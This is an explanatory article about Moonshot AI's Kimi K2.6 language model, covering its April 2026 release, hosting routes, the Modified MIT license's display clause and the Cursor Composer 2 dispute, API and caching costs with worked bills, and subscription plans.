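# Kimi K2.6: License, Prices and Launch-Day Hosting

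## What did Moonshot release, and how could people get it?

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model, a program that reads text and writes replies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on April 20, 2026, mainly for programming and for long tasks that it carries out by itself with software tools. People could use K2.6 on Moonshot's website, pay for access by the amount of text, or download the model and run it on their own machines. Because anyone could download it, other companies could sell access too, and some did from the first day.

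Moonshot's legal name is Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd., according to AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*. Just before K2.6 launched, the company's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million and its valuation reached $18 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). The company's release log, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Open Platform* (2025), dates the launch of the first K2 model to July 11, 2025, and that of K2 Thinking, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, to November 6. K2.5 followed in January 2026 and K2.6 in April.

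K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5. Its model card, the technical description that accompanies a download, is *Kimi K2.6* on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish and fetch open models. According to the card, operators can reuse their K2.5 setup directly, so a company that already ran K2.5 had little new engineering to do before it could offer K2.6.

### Weights, tokens and the size of the model

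Moonshot published K2.6's weights and code under a Modified MIT license, which permits commercial use and adds one duty for very large products. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that make up most of a language model. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and anyone with the finished weights and a program to run them has a working copy of the model. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Moonshot did not disclose its training data or methods. Moonshot calls the model "open source", but "open weights" is more exact because outsiders can run and modify K2.6 but could not retrace how Moonshot made it.

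Most users never download the weights. They send text to a model running on someone else's machines, which programmers do through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests from one program to another and getting replies. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi API overview*, Moonshot's API follows the format of OpenAI's, so a developer can switch software from OpenAI's models to Kimi, or away from Kimi later, with few changes.

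API providers bill by the token, a unit of text that may be a short word or a piece of a long one. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* estimates that a token in English is roughly three or four characters. If a user sends the model a 100-page contract of 250,000 characters and asks for a one-paragraph summary, the input is roughly 60,000 to 85,000 tokens and the summary perhaps 200. Providers count input and output separately because they make different demands on the hardware. The model can process the contract's tokens in parallel because the whole text is there from the start, but it has to write the summary one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. At launch, Moonshot charged about four times as much for an output token as for a new input token.

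K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 32 billion for any one token. Nearly every layer contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts. The layer selects eight of them for each token, and one further expert handles every token. Because the layer selects again at each token, a long answer can draw on a large share of the experts. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) incorrectly describes the eight as serving a whole prompt. A host needs only the computation of a fairly small model but the memory of a huge one, since any expert may be needed next.

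Moonshot reduced the memory K2.6 needs by storing its weights as 4-bit integers, a technique called INT4 quantization. A trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, compared with 2,000 at 16 bits, a common alternative. Rounding weights this coarsely after training can damage a model. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Moonshot trained K2.6 with the quantization already in place, so hosts can run the compact version as released instead of compressing the model themselves.

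The context window, the amount of text the model can handle in one request, is 262,144 tokens. Some catalogs write the same number as 256K and others as 262.1K. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* equates it to about 384 A4 pages, which is more than three times the length of the lawyer's contract.

K2.6 accepts text, images and video, though video support depended on how people accessed the model. The model card calls video chat experimental and says it is available only through Moonshot's own API "for now". NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, an entry in the chipmaker's model catalog, lists video frames among the inputs, so the limit may not have applied everywhere.

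The model also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, and an instant mode, in which it answers straight away. On Moonshot's API, Artificial Analysis measured about 98 seconds to the first token of the answer with reasoning and about 6 seconds without. Reasoning tokens count as output, so thinking also costs more money. Thinking is the default, and the setting that turns it off has a different name on Moonshot's API than on servers that run vLLM or SGLang, two programs Moonshot recommends for hosting the model. A developer who changes hosts and overlooks this may keep paying for reasoning they meant to turn off.

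### The routes to the model

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.6*, lists four of the company's own services that offer the model: the Kimi website, the Kimi app, the API and the programming assistant Kimi Code. People could also download the model or use it through outside hosts.

| Route | Who runs the machines | Who sets the price | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi website and app | Moonshot | Moonshot: free, or a paid membership | Moonshot's |
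| Moonshot's API | Moonshot | Moonshot, per token | Moonshot's |
| Kimi Code | Moonshot | Moonshot, through the membership | Moonshot's |
| Download from Hugging Face | The user, on owned or rented hardware | Nobody charges for the weights; the user pays for the hardware | The Modified MIT license |
| Outside host | The host | The host | The host's, alongside the license |

The website and app were the simplest way to use K2.6, and the free tier made them the cheapest, but they come with restrictions that the download lacks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), in the mainland China version that took effect on November 12, describes the service as meant for personal study, research, daily life and entertainment. Users may not resell the service or use it to develop competing products without Moonshot's authorization. Moonshot may use their prompts and the model's replies to improve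 its models unless they write to the company to object. Users outside the mainland have separate terms, and the November version took effect half a year after the launch, so the wording in April may have been different. Under the November terms, a company that wanted to build a rival chatbot on K2.6 would need Moonshot's permission to do so through the Kimi service, whereas the license on the weights already allows it.

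Moonshot sells its API separately from the Kimi membership. The API has no subscription plan, and developers pay only for the tokens they use. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code*, the coding assistant of the same name is a benefit of the membership and can be used in a terminal (a text-command window) or a code editor. The assistant's software runs on the programmer's computer, while the model runs on Moonshot's servers.

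A Kimi Code subscriber also has less control over which model they use. The service calls its model "kimi-for-coding", and Moonshot decides which model that name refers to. In early 2026 it was K2.5. *Kimi突发K2.8* (程, 2026) reported that Moonshot switched it to K2.8 Preview on September 11 without changing the name. Subscribers didn't have to do anything to get the new model. Somebody who had downloaded K2.6 in April would still have had the same model in September.

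Downloading the model gives users the most control, but it is also the most demanding option because they need server-class hardware and the skill to run it. The download includes only the model. Moonshot's announcement includes finished websites that K2.6 Agent produced from a single prompt, but that product came with ready-made tools and control software. Anyone working from the weights has to supply comparable tools.

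Outside hosts supply the hardware but set their own terms. NVIDIA's trial service applies NVIDIA's trial terms and its Open Model Agreement, and lists Moonshot's license as additional information. Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.6* offers the model under a single license with unified billing, so a corporate customer deals with Microsoft and doesn't need a Moonshot account. That may be the whole appeal for a business that cannot or will not send its data to a Chinese company.

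### The release date and the April 13 preview

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a worldwide network of servers, announced the model on its own platform that day. In a report time-stamped 7:04 p.m. in New York on April 20, SiliconANGLE wrote that Moonshot released it "today". Microsoft labels its version 2026-04-20, and Artificial Analysis lists the same release date.

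Some outlets give a date one day later. *China's Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.6* (Lv, 2026) dates the launch to April 21, and CnTechPost published its story that day. The difference is probably due to time zones or next-day reporting. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in April, so when it was noon on April 20 in New York, April 21 was beginning in China.

NVIDIA's catalog gives April 29 as the release date both on its own service and on Hugging Face. That date is plausible for NVIDIA's service but almost certainly wrong for Hugging Face, because *Introducing Kimi K2.6 in Microsoft Foundry* (Savage, 2026) announced on April 22 that Microsoft had added K2.6 to Foundry, its platform for AI models. NVIDIA probably entered the date of its own listing twice.

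K2.6 may have reached some customers a week early. Build Fast with AI's *Kimi Code K2.6 Preview* (2026), a training company's blog post of April 14, says that testers had spent a week with a "K2.6-code-preview" while their screens still showed K2.5. It also says that on April 13 Moonshot confirmed the new model in an email and gave it to all Kimi Code subscribers. The post is thin evidence for these details, especially the claim that every subscriber got the model. It is easier to believe that some kind of preview took place, because Moonshot's announcement mentions beta tests by enterprises, though without dates, and Moonshot quietly changed the model inside Kimi Code again in September. Even if subscribers did have a preview, nothing suggests that outsiders could download the weights before April 20.

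### K2.6 in December 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3, a newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro followed on October 23, with its weights announced for November 4. Within the K2 family, K2.6 has also been followed by K2.7 Code, a specialized programming model, and K2.8 Preview.

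Moonshot AI discontinued the original K2 series on its API on May 25 and K2.5 on August 31, according to its *Model List*. The company has barred newly registered API users from the K2 series since October 31, and it plans to retire the whole series, including K2.6, by the end of December 2026. Existing customers can still call K2.6 in early December, but they have only weeks to move their software to another model or host.

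Outside hosts decide for themselves when to stop offering K2.6. Doubleword's *Kimi K2.6* shows that the host withdrew the model on October 30 and now recommends replacing it with GLM 5.3, from a different developer. Artificial Analysis marks K2.6 as deprecated and suggests K3, but still counts ten companies that sell access to K2.6. Moonshot's shutdown will end its own API service for K2.6 but will not stop the copies that those companies and other users run on their own machines.

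## What does the license allow and require?

Moonshot's shutdown will not end anyone's right to run K2.6, because the license on the weights has no end date. It is the MIT License, a short software license in use since the 1980s, plus one sentence that Moonshot added. That sentence applies only to very large commercial products, and everyone else gets K2.6 on the same terms as much free software.

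### What the MIT text permits

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), the file that comes with K2 Thinking, permits anyone who obtains a copy to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, free of charge. A hosting company can therefore charge for access without giving Moonshot a share. A hospital can train the model further on its own records and keep the result private. A software firm can sublicense its modified version to customers under its own contract, which may be stricter than Moonshot's license. Some other free-software licenses, such as the GNU General Public License, prevent this by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms.

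The MIT text's only condition is that anyone who passes on a copy of the software, or a substantial part of it, must include the copyright line and the permission text. Moonshot had to do this itself when it released K2.6. Moonshot AI's *THIRD_PARTY_NOTICES*, a file in the K2.6 download, lists two program files from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reproduces DeepSeek's copyright line and license. Moonshot did not have to do anything else to use the code, such as ask DeepSeek, pay it, or mention it on the Kimi website.

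The notice requirement applies to copies of the model, not to its output. A company that runs K2.6 on its own servers and sends customers only the replies has not given them a copy, so it does not have to include the notice.

The rest of the MIT text protects Moonshot. The software comes "as is", without warranty, and the developers accept no liability for damage. If K2.6 writes a faulty payroll program, the company that relied on it bears the loss.

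### The sentence Moonshot added

Moonshot's addition applies to any commercial product or service that uses the model, or a derivative work of it, and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The company behind the product must "prominently display" the model's name on the product's user interface. The company does not have to pay Moonshot a fee, get its approval or report user numbers or revenue to it.

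The name that the license requires has changed since the first K2. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the July 2025 license, which required "Kimi K2", and K2 Thinking kept that wording in November. Moonshot updated the name for K2.5, and a Hacker News commenter quoted that license with the same thresholds and the words "Kimi K2.5".

The required name for K2.6 is very probably "Kimi K2.6". The blog AI Beat (2026) reports this directly, and systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*, a wiki entry, describes the K2 licenses as requiring "the applicable Kimi model name". Neither is a strong source, but NVIDIA seems to have read the license the same way. The license paragraph in its catalog entry ends with the words "Kimi K2.6" standing alone, with no obvious purpose except to satisfy the display clause. A company in doubt can safely use the longer name, since "Kimi K2.6" also contains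 "Kimi K2".

AI Beat describes the thresholds as applying to companies, but in the K2 and K2.5 licenses they apply to products and services. This makes a large difference to a company that sells more than one product or service.

### Four cases

Suppose a startup earns $2 million a month from a legal research tool that runs on K2.6 and has a few thousand customers. It is far below the revenue threshold and even further below the user threshold, so it can sell the tool under its own brand without mentioning Kimi anywhere. A free app might reach a threshold sooner, because 100 million monthly users are enough even if the app earns very little from advertising.

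Now suppose the legal tool grows to $25 million a month in revenue. The startup must display "Kimi K2.6" prominently on the screen, even though its customers are still only a few thousand law firms. The same rule applies to an accounting program that earns $25 million a month and uses K2.6 only to summarize invoices, because it doesn't matter how much of the revenue K2.6 brings in. On a literal reading, however, a company with two separate products that each earn $15 million a month doesn't have to display the name, because neither product exceeds the threshold.

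A large company that uses K2.6 only internally probably has no obligations either. If a bank runs the model on its own servers to help employees search company policies, the search tool is not a commercial product, however much the bank earns. The answer is less certain if the bank's programmers use K2.6 to write code for its mobile app, because someone could argue that the bank is using the model "for" a commercial product. The more natural reading is that the model has to run inside the product, since otherwise the bank would have to advertise a programming tool to customers using the app.

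The duty also applies to modified models. If a social network with 300 million monthly users fine-tunes K2.6 (trains it further on its own data), renames it and builds it into its app, the network must still display "Kimi K2.6". Fine-tuning starts from Moonshot's weights, so the result is a derivative work in the ordinary sense. More training would not remove the duty, because the clause sets no minimum for how much of K2.6 must remain. Distillation, which means training a separate model on K2.6's answers, might avoid it. The new model would contain none of Moonshot's weights, and a court would probably not call it a derivative work.

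### Where the wording is unclear

Whether a product meets the thresholds depends on what counts as one product. If an office suite earns $500 million a month and includes an assistant that runs on K2.6, the relevant product could be the suite or the assistant. A company that charges nothing extra for the assistant could claim that the assistant has no revenue. Moonshot closed this kind of gap in its stricter license for K3, which counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates together, but the K2 wording has no such rule. It also has no averaging period, so a product that earns $25 million in December and $18 million in January may have to meet the display requirement in December but not in January.

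The license does not define "prominently" either. A menu where users pick "Kimi K2.6" from a list of models would very likely qualify, but a credits page three clicks deep probably would not. A line in the footer, or a label that appears only when the user opens the settings, falls somewhere in between. Some products, such as a telephone assistant, have no screen on which to display the name.

It is also unclear whether the clause applies to an app that uses K2.6 through a host. The MIT permission goes to people "obtaining a copy" of the software, and an app that sends requests to a host's servers never obtains one. The host does, and if it is above the thresholds, it can meet the duty by listing the model by name. One could argue that the app maker needs no permission from Moonshot and so owes it no duty. The opposing argument is that the app maker is still using the software for a commercial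 product, as the clause puts it. If the first argument is right, a very large app could avoid the display requirement by using a host instead of running the model itself.

Moonshot's license has no terms for what happens after a breach, such as a grace period or a rule for ending the permission, and it doesn't specify which country's law applies. The consequences would depend largely on whether a court treated the duty to display the name as a condition of the license or as a separate promise. If it is a condition, a company that leaves out the name has no permission to use the model and infringes Moonshot's copyright, so Moonshot could ask a court to stop it. If it is only a promise, the company keeps its license and Moonshot can claim compensation for the missing credit, which would be hard to value.

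An American precedent helps Moonshot somewhat. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the credit requirements in an open-source license were conditions. That license used the words "provided that" to tie the permission to the requirements. Moonshot's sentence comes at the end of the file, after the disclaimer of liability, rather than next to the MIT condition about notices. Moonshot would also have to show that copyright protects model weights, which courts have not settled.

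### Cursor's Composer 2

The best-known dispute over Moonshot's license concerned K2.5 and took place a month before K2.6 came out. On March 19, 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, launched a programming model under its own brand, Composer 2. It did not mention Kimi in the launch post.

A developer named Fynn soon found an internal identifier in a response from Cursor's API and posted it on X, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* reproduces the identifier, which ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Readers took this to mean Kimi K2.5, further trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for successful attempts), with a training date of March 17.

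Moonshot responded on March 20 with a congratulatory statement, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The company wrote that it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" for Composer 2, and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor confirmed the origin too. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi and said that Cursor would state the origins of its models more clearly in future announcements.

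Under the public license alone, Cursor would almost certainly have had to display "Kimi K2.5". *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts the company's revenue at more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the threshold. The license covers derivative works regardless of how much new training they include, so Robinson's point about computing would not have exempted Cursor, though it may be a fair answer to anyone who thought the company had merely relabeled someone else's model.

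But Moonshot owns the rights to its model and can grant a customer different terms, and its statement implies that it did so for Cursor, directly or through Fireworks. Those terms are not public. They may have released Cursor from the display duty, or the duty may still have applied and Cursor may have neglected it. Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of a breach, so the episode settled none of the legal questions about the clause.

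The Composer 2 case did show how hard the clause is to enforce. The model's origin became public because Cursor had left a name in its own software. A company more careful with its identifiers could have kept the secret for much longer, and the license gives Moonshot no right to inspect anyone's product. The publicity led Cursor to give credit within days, which the clause alone might not have achieved. But Sanger's promise covered announcements, while the clause requires the name on the product itself.

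Moonshot may have had good reasons to be friendly. An admired American company was now widely known to have chosen its model, and a quarrel might have driven away a customer that had other options. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about the successor model Composer 2.5, reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware and may soon not need Moonshot's. The clause applies only to companies with large products, many of which can afford to switch models or train their own.

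### Is K2.6 open source?

Moonshot AI subtitled its launch post "Advancing Open-Source Coding", and its model card also describes K2.6 as open-source. Whether K2.6 is open-source depends on both the sentence added to the license and the material Moonshot kept private.

The usual standard for open-source software is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria that the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, has maintained since 1998. An open-source license must let people redistribute and modify the software, must not discriminate against any person, group or field of activity, and must not depend on a particular technology or style of interface. The OSI reviews each license text separately. It has approved the MIT License but not Moonshot's modified version, which K2.6 uses.

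It is harder to say whether Moonshot's text could pass a review. Critics can point to the thresholds, which give large companies a duty that small ones don't have, and to the phrase "user interface", which implies a product with a screen. But in 2007 the OSI approved the Common Public Attribution License, which lets a developer require an on-screen credit, so a display duty does not in itself disqualify a license. The thresholds also exclude nobody, since they only exempt smaller users from a duty that Moonshot could have placed on everyone.

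ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog that helps companies identify the licenses in their software, contains a license text from the developer MiniMax that requires every commercial product, whatever its size, to display "MiniMax M2.7". This avoids the complaint about discrimination because it treats all companies alike, but it burdens nearly all of them more than Moonshot's license does. ScanCode LicenseDB classes Moonshot's license as "Permissive", its category for licenses with few conditions, which fairly describes how the license works for most users.

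The missing training material is a more serious objection. Open-source software comes with the source code that programmers write and change. Weights are only a partial equivalent, because outsiders cannot retrace the training from them. In 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI, which requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. K2.6 does not meet that standard, because Moonshot has not disclosed the training data or released the training code.

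The European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades models on openness, applies a similar test. One criterion in its *Kimi K2* entry is whether OSI-approved licenses cover the whole project, including data and training code. Its entry for the model before K2.6, *Kimi K2.5*, lists public weights and a code repository that contains no training code.

Moonshot's use of "open source" is still understandable. Many AI developers use the term for any model with downloadable weights, and a programmer who reads it in Moonshot's announcement will mostly get what they expect, which is a model they can download, change and sell without paying a fee. Moonshot also cannot refuse anyone K2.6, whereas Meta's Llama licenses required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. Moonshot has also become more careful with its wording, and Willison gives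 it credit for consistently calling K3 "open weight". That is the better term for K2.6 as well, mainly because the training data and code are missing, and secondarily because of the display clause.

### DeepSeek V4's plain MIT license

DeepSeek V4, one of K2.6's main rivals among open-weight models, uses the unmodified MIT License. Its users get the same permissions and must include the same notice in copies, but they never have to credit DeepSeek on screen. The four cases above illustrate the differences and include MiniMax's version for comparison.

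| Case | DeepSeek V4 (plain MIT) | Kimi K2.6 (Modified MIT) | MiniMax M2.7 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup product earning $2 million a month | No display | No display | Display |
| Product earning $25 million a month | No display | Display | Display |
| Internal use at a large company | No display | Probably no display | Probably no display |
| Fine-tuned model in an app with 300 million users | No display | Display | Display |

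For a company above the thresholds, the display costs almost nothing, but the drawback is that customers learn which model the product uses. An American software firm may not want to tell banks or government agencies that its product runs on a Chinese model, even if the model is hosted entirely on American servers. DeepSeek V4's license does not require the firm to tell them, though a customer's contract or a local law still might.

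Plain MIT also saves legal work. Most corporate lawyers know the text and many companies approve it automatically, but someone has to read Moonshot's version and decide what it means for the product. A startup with no revenue may review it too, because a future buyer of the company could already be above the thresholds. This is a modest advantage for DeepSeek and should rarely decide the choice of model by itself.

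DeepSeek V4 does not fully meet the OSI's definition of open source AI either. Its license is OSI-approved, but DeepSeek has not published the model's training data.

### Terms that hosts add

A company that gets K2.6 from a host may have to accept the host's terms as well as Moonshot's license, because the MIT text permits hosts to sell and sublicense the model on their own terms.

Companies that want to run K2.6 on their own machines can get it from NVIDIA in a container, a package that includes the software needed to serve the model. They must accept the NVIDIA Software License Agreement and product-specific terms for the container, and the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement for the model. As with the trial service, NVIDIA lists Moonshot's license only as "Additional Information". A company with a product above the thresholds should assume that the display duty still applies, because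 NVIDIA can add its own duties but has no evident right to waive Moonshot's.

Hosts can also forbid things that Moonshot allows. Databricks, a data-processing company, bars customers from using the Kimi models on its platform, or their output, to build or train anything that competes with the models. The Modified MIT license has no such ban. Databricks also calls the models "proprietary" in its terms.

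## What does it cost to use K2.6 through Moonshot?

Moonshot sold K2.6 through its API and through the Kimi membership. Per million tokens, the API cost $0.95 for new input, $0.16 for cached input and $4.00 for output, before tax. Paid memberships started at $19 a month, or $15 a month with annual billing.

### The API rates

All three rates are higher for K2.6 than for the previous model, K2.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.6 Pricing* and *Multi-modal Model Kimi K2.5 Pricing*.

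| Price per million tokens | K2.5 | K2.6 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input (cache miss) | $0.60 | $0.95 | 58% |
| Cached input (cache hit) | $0.10 | $0.16 | 60% |
| Output | $3.00 | $4.00 | 33% |

These were the prices from the start. The blog post *Kimi K2.6 Pricing* (Super Jarvis, 2026) lists the same figures, copied from Moonshot's site on April 21, the day after the release. The output price rose the least, so the increase was smaller for customers who mostly use the model to write than for those who feed it long documents.

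Some launch reports gave K2.6's input price as $0.60, which was the price of K2.5. Tiny Core Studios (2026) made this mistake and concluded that Claude Opus 4.7, at $5.00, cost 8.3 times as much. At the correct price, Opus 4.7 costs 5.3 times as much for new input.

The increase may have been larger for customers who owe sales tax. Moonshot AI's *Product Pricing*, a page from a company test site in early April, describes K2.5's prices as including tax, whereas K2.6's exclude it. If Moonshot billed that way, the price of a million tokens of new input rose from $0.60 to $1.14 for a customer with a 20% tax rate. However, a test site is weak evidence, and the prices on Moonshot's later K2.5 page also exclude tax.

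Images and video also count as tokens. The count depends on the resolution and, for video, on the number of frames the model processes. Developers can send a file to a separate service that estimates the count before they pay to process it. Moonshot AI advises against images larger than 4K, which take longer to process without improving the model's understanding of them.

Web search is the main charge that doesn't depend on tokens. Moonshot AI's *API Billing Guide* lists a fee of ¥0.03 per search (less than half a US cent) on the company's platform for mainland China. An agent that searches 200 times in a day would add ¥6 to the day's bill, plus the cost of the tokens in the results. However, K2.6 could not use Moonshot's built-in search in thinking mode, so developers had to turn thinking off or supply their own search tool.

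### How caching works

A language model keeps no memory between API calls, so to continue a conversation, the customer's program resends all of it with the new message at the end. This resending matters most for agents, which are programs that let a model read files, run commands and react to the results over many calls. Cloudflare points out in its guide to caching that consecutive requests from a coding agent often differ by only a few lines.

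Caching lets the service avoid processing the repeated part again. For each token, the model computes a set of intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 50,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same, so Moonshot can store them after the first request and reuse them for the second. A change near the beginning alters the values for everything that follows, so the cache can reuse only an unbroken stretch of text from the start of the request, called the prefix.

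For the lawyer with the 100-page contract, caching makes the second question much cheaper than the first. If the contract is 70,000 tokens long, sending it once costs about 6.7 cents. If the next request starts with the same contract, those tokens cost 1.1 cents.

Moonshot automatically caches repeated text for K2.6 customers, provided that the earlier request had more than 256 tokens, according to its guide *Use the Context Caching Feature of Kimi API*. It charges separately for cache storage only on its K3 models. Caching can cut K2.6's input bill by at most 83%, because a cached token costs 17% as much as a new one. That is less than the savings of up to 90% that Moonshot promises in the guide for some situations.

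Customers can lose the discount through small mistakes in their software. If a program puts the current time at the top of every request, the prefix changes each time and nothing after the time can come from the cache. Moonshot AI recommends putting instructions and reference documents first, in a fixed order, and anything that changes at the end.

Even a carefully written program will sometimes miss the cache. In *Cached tokens drop when tool has interleaved thinking*, a thread on Moonshot's developer forum, a staff member said that the company runs several clusters of machines, each with its own cache. A follow-up request may reach a cluster that hasn't processed the conversation before. Developers can reduce this risk by giving every request in a session the same label, called a "prompt_cache_key". Moonshot then sends those requests to the same cluster where possible.

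### A worked bill

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent makes 40 calls to K2.6. The first request contains 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. K2.6 writes 1,000 tokens in each call. The agent adds these to the next request, along with 1,000 tokens of results, such as an error message. Each request is therefore 2,000 tokens longer than the one before, and the last contains 88,000 tokens.

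The total input is the sum of all 40 requests:

40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,960,000 tokens

Only 88,000 of the 1,960,000 input tokens are new, with 10,000 in the first request and 2,000 in each of the other 39. With perfect caching, the remaining 1,872,000 are cache hits. The output is 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 tokens.

| | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
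|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6, perfect caching | 88,000 tokens: $0.084 | 1,872,000 tokens: $0.300 | 40,000 tokens: $0.160 | **$0.54** |
| K2.6, no caching | 1,960,000 tokens: $1.862 | None | 40,000 tokens: $0.160 | **$2.02** |
| K2.5, perfect caching | 88,000 tokens: $0.053 | 1,872,000 tokens: $0.187 | 40,000 tokens: $0.120 | **$0.36** |

Caching cuts the bill by almost three quarters. Cached input has the lowest rate but is still the largest item on the bill, because the agent sends the early parts of the conversation up to 40 times. The same job costs 51% more on K2.6 than on K2.5, which is close to the rise in the two input prices and well above the rise in the output price.

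Real sessions will usually cost between the two K2.6 totals. If the last request reaches the wrong cluster, 86,000 tokens are billed at $0.95 per million instead of $0.16, which adds about 7 cents. A miss on the second call would add less than a cent because there are so few tokens to reread.

With perfect caching, doubling a session from 40 calls to 80 nearly triples the bill, to $1.59, because each call includes the whole conversation so far. Two separate 40-call sessions would together cost $1.09. A programmer can therefore save money by starting a new session for each task that doesn't depend on the earlier conversation.

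### Why reasoning raises the bill

Moonshot bills reasoning as output, so the reasoning can cost far more than the answer. The lawyer's 200-token summary costs 0.08 cents. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, that reasoning costs 0.8 cents, ten times as much as the summary.

In an agent session, reasoning also adds to the input. Moonshot AI's *Using Thinking Models* tells developers to send the reasoning back with each request during a task, so the model can continue from it. If K2.6 wrote an extra 2,000 tokens of reasoning on each of the 40 calls in the example, its output would triple to 120,000 tokens and the context would grow by 4,000 tokens per call. With perfect caching, the bill would rise from $0.54 to about $1.17. Output accounts for $0.32 of the increase and input for the other $0.31.

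K2.6 also tends to reason at greater length than K2.5. Artificial Analysis counted about 82 million reasoning tokens when it ran K2.5 through its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, in January 2026, and about 160 million for K2.6 in April. At each model's output price, those tokens cost roughly $246 for K2.5 and $640 for K2.6. A customer with similar work could therefore have seen the reasoning part of the bill rise by 160%, although the output price rose by only 33%. The tests include many hard problems, so the difference may be smaller for routine requests.

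Developers can limit the cost by turning thinking off for simple jobs, such as sorting emails into categories. They can also lower the maximum length of a reply, which is 32,768 tokens by default and covers both the reasoning and the answer. At that length, the output of a single call costs 13 cents. Setting the limit too low can waste money, because the model may use all the tokens on reasoning and leave the answer unfinished. Moonshot recommends allowing at least 16,000 tokens.

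By default, K2.6 ignores its reasoning from earlier turns, which keeps the context short. Developers can keep that reasoning instead, an option that K2.5 lacked, according to Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models*. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* reports Moonshot's claim that keeping it improves coding.

Dropping old reasoning, the default, can cost more because it changes the prefix. The staff member in the forum thread described this effect for K2.5, and K2.6 probably behaves the same way. Suppose half of the 40,000 output tokens in the worked example were reasoning, and the programmer then asks a follow-up question. If the service drops the reasoning, it must process about 59,000 tokens of later conversation as new input, which costs 5.6 cents. If it keeps the reasoning, it can read about 79,000 tokens from the cache for 1.3 cents. But the extra 20,000 tokens add 0.3 cents to each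 later call, so keeping the reasoning saves money on a quick follow-up but costs more over another long task, once that task passes about 15 calls.

### The blended price of $0.70

Many comparison sites combine a model's rates into one number. Artificial Analysis gives K2.6 a blended price of $0.70 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that this figure assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token:

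(7 × $0.16 + 2 × $0.95 + 1 × $4.00) ÷ 10 = $0.702

Few customers will have exactly this mix. In the worked example with perfect caching, 94% of the tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 2% are output, so a million tokens cost $0.27. Without caching, the same session costs $1.01 per million. A chatbot that receives a 500-token question and writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and answer costs $3.24 per million, because three quarters of its tokens are output.

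Artificial Analysis uses a different mix, three input tokens to one output token with no caching, to sort proprietary models into price classes. At that mix, K2.6 would cost $1.71 per million tokens. Customers can estimate their own bill by measuring the three kinds of tokens in a sample of their work and applying the separate rates. Even a blended price based on that sample doesn't account for one model needing more tokens than another for the same task.

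### The subscription plans

Kimi members pay a fixed amount for an allowance of credits instead of paying for each token. At K2.6's launch there were five plans, which Moonshot had named after musical tempos. Moonshot AI's *Pricing details* gives these prices and approximate monthly allowances:

| Plan | Billed monthly | Billed yearly, per month | Agent tasks per month | Tasks at once | Professional database calls |
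|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adagio | Free | Free | 6 | 1 | 200 |
| Moderato | $19 | $15 | 60 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Allegretto | $39 | $31 | 150 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Allegro | $99 | $79 | 360 | 4 | 12,000 |
| Vivace | $199 | $159 | 720 | 4 | 24,000 |

Moonshot AI listed the same monthly prices and allowances on April 22, two days after the release. Paying annually saves about a fifth, with yearly savings ranging from $48 on Moderato to $480 on Vivace, but commits the customer to a service whose models change every few months.

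The numbers of agent tasks are estimates. Moonshot gives each plan a pool of credits, deducts credits according to the tokens used, and calculates how many tasks of typical size the pool would cover. All features draw on the same pool, so generating slides leaves fewer credits for programming.

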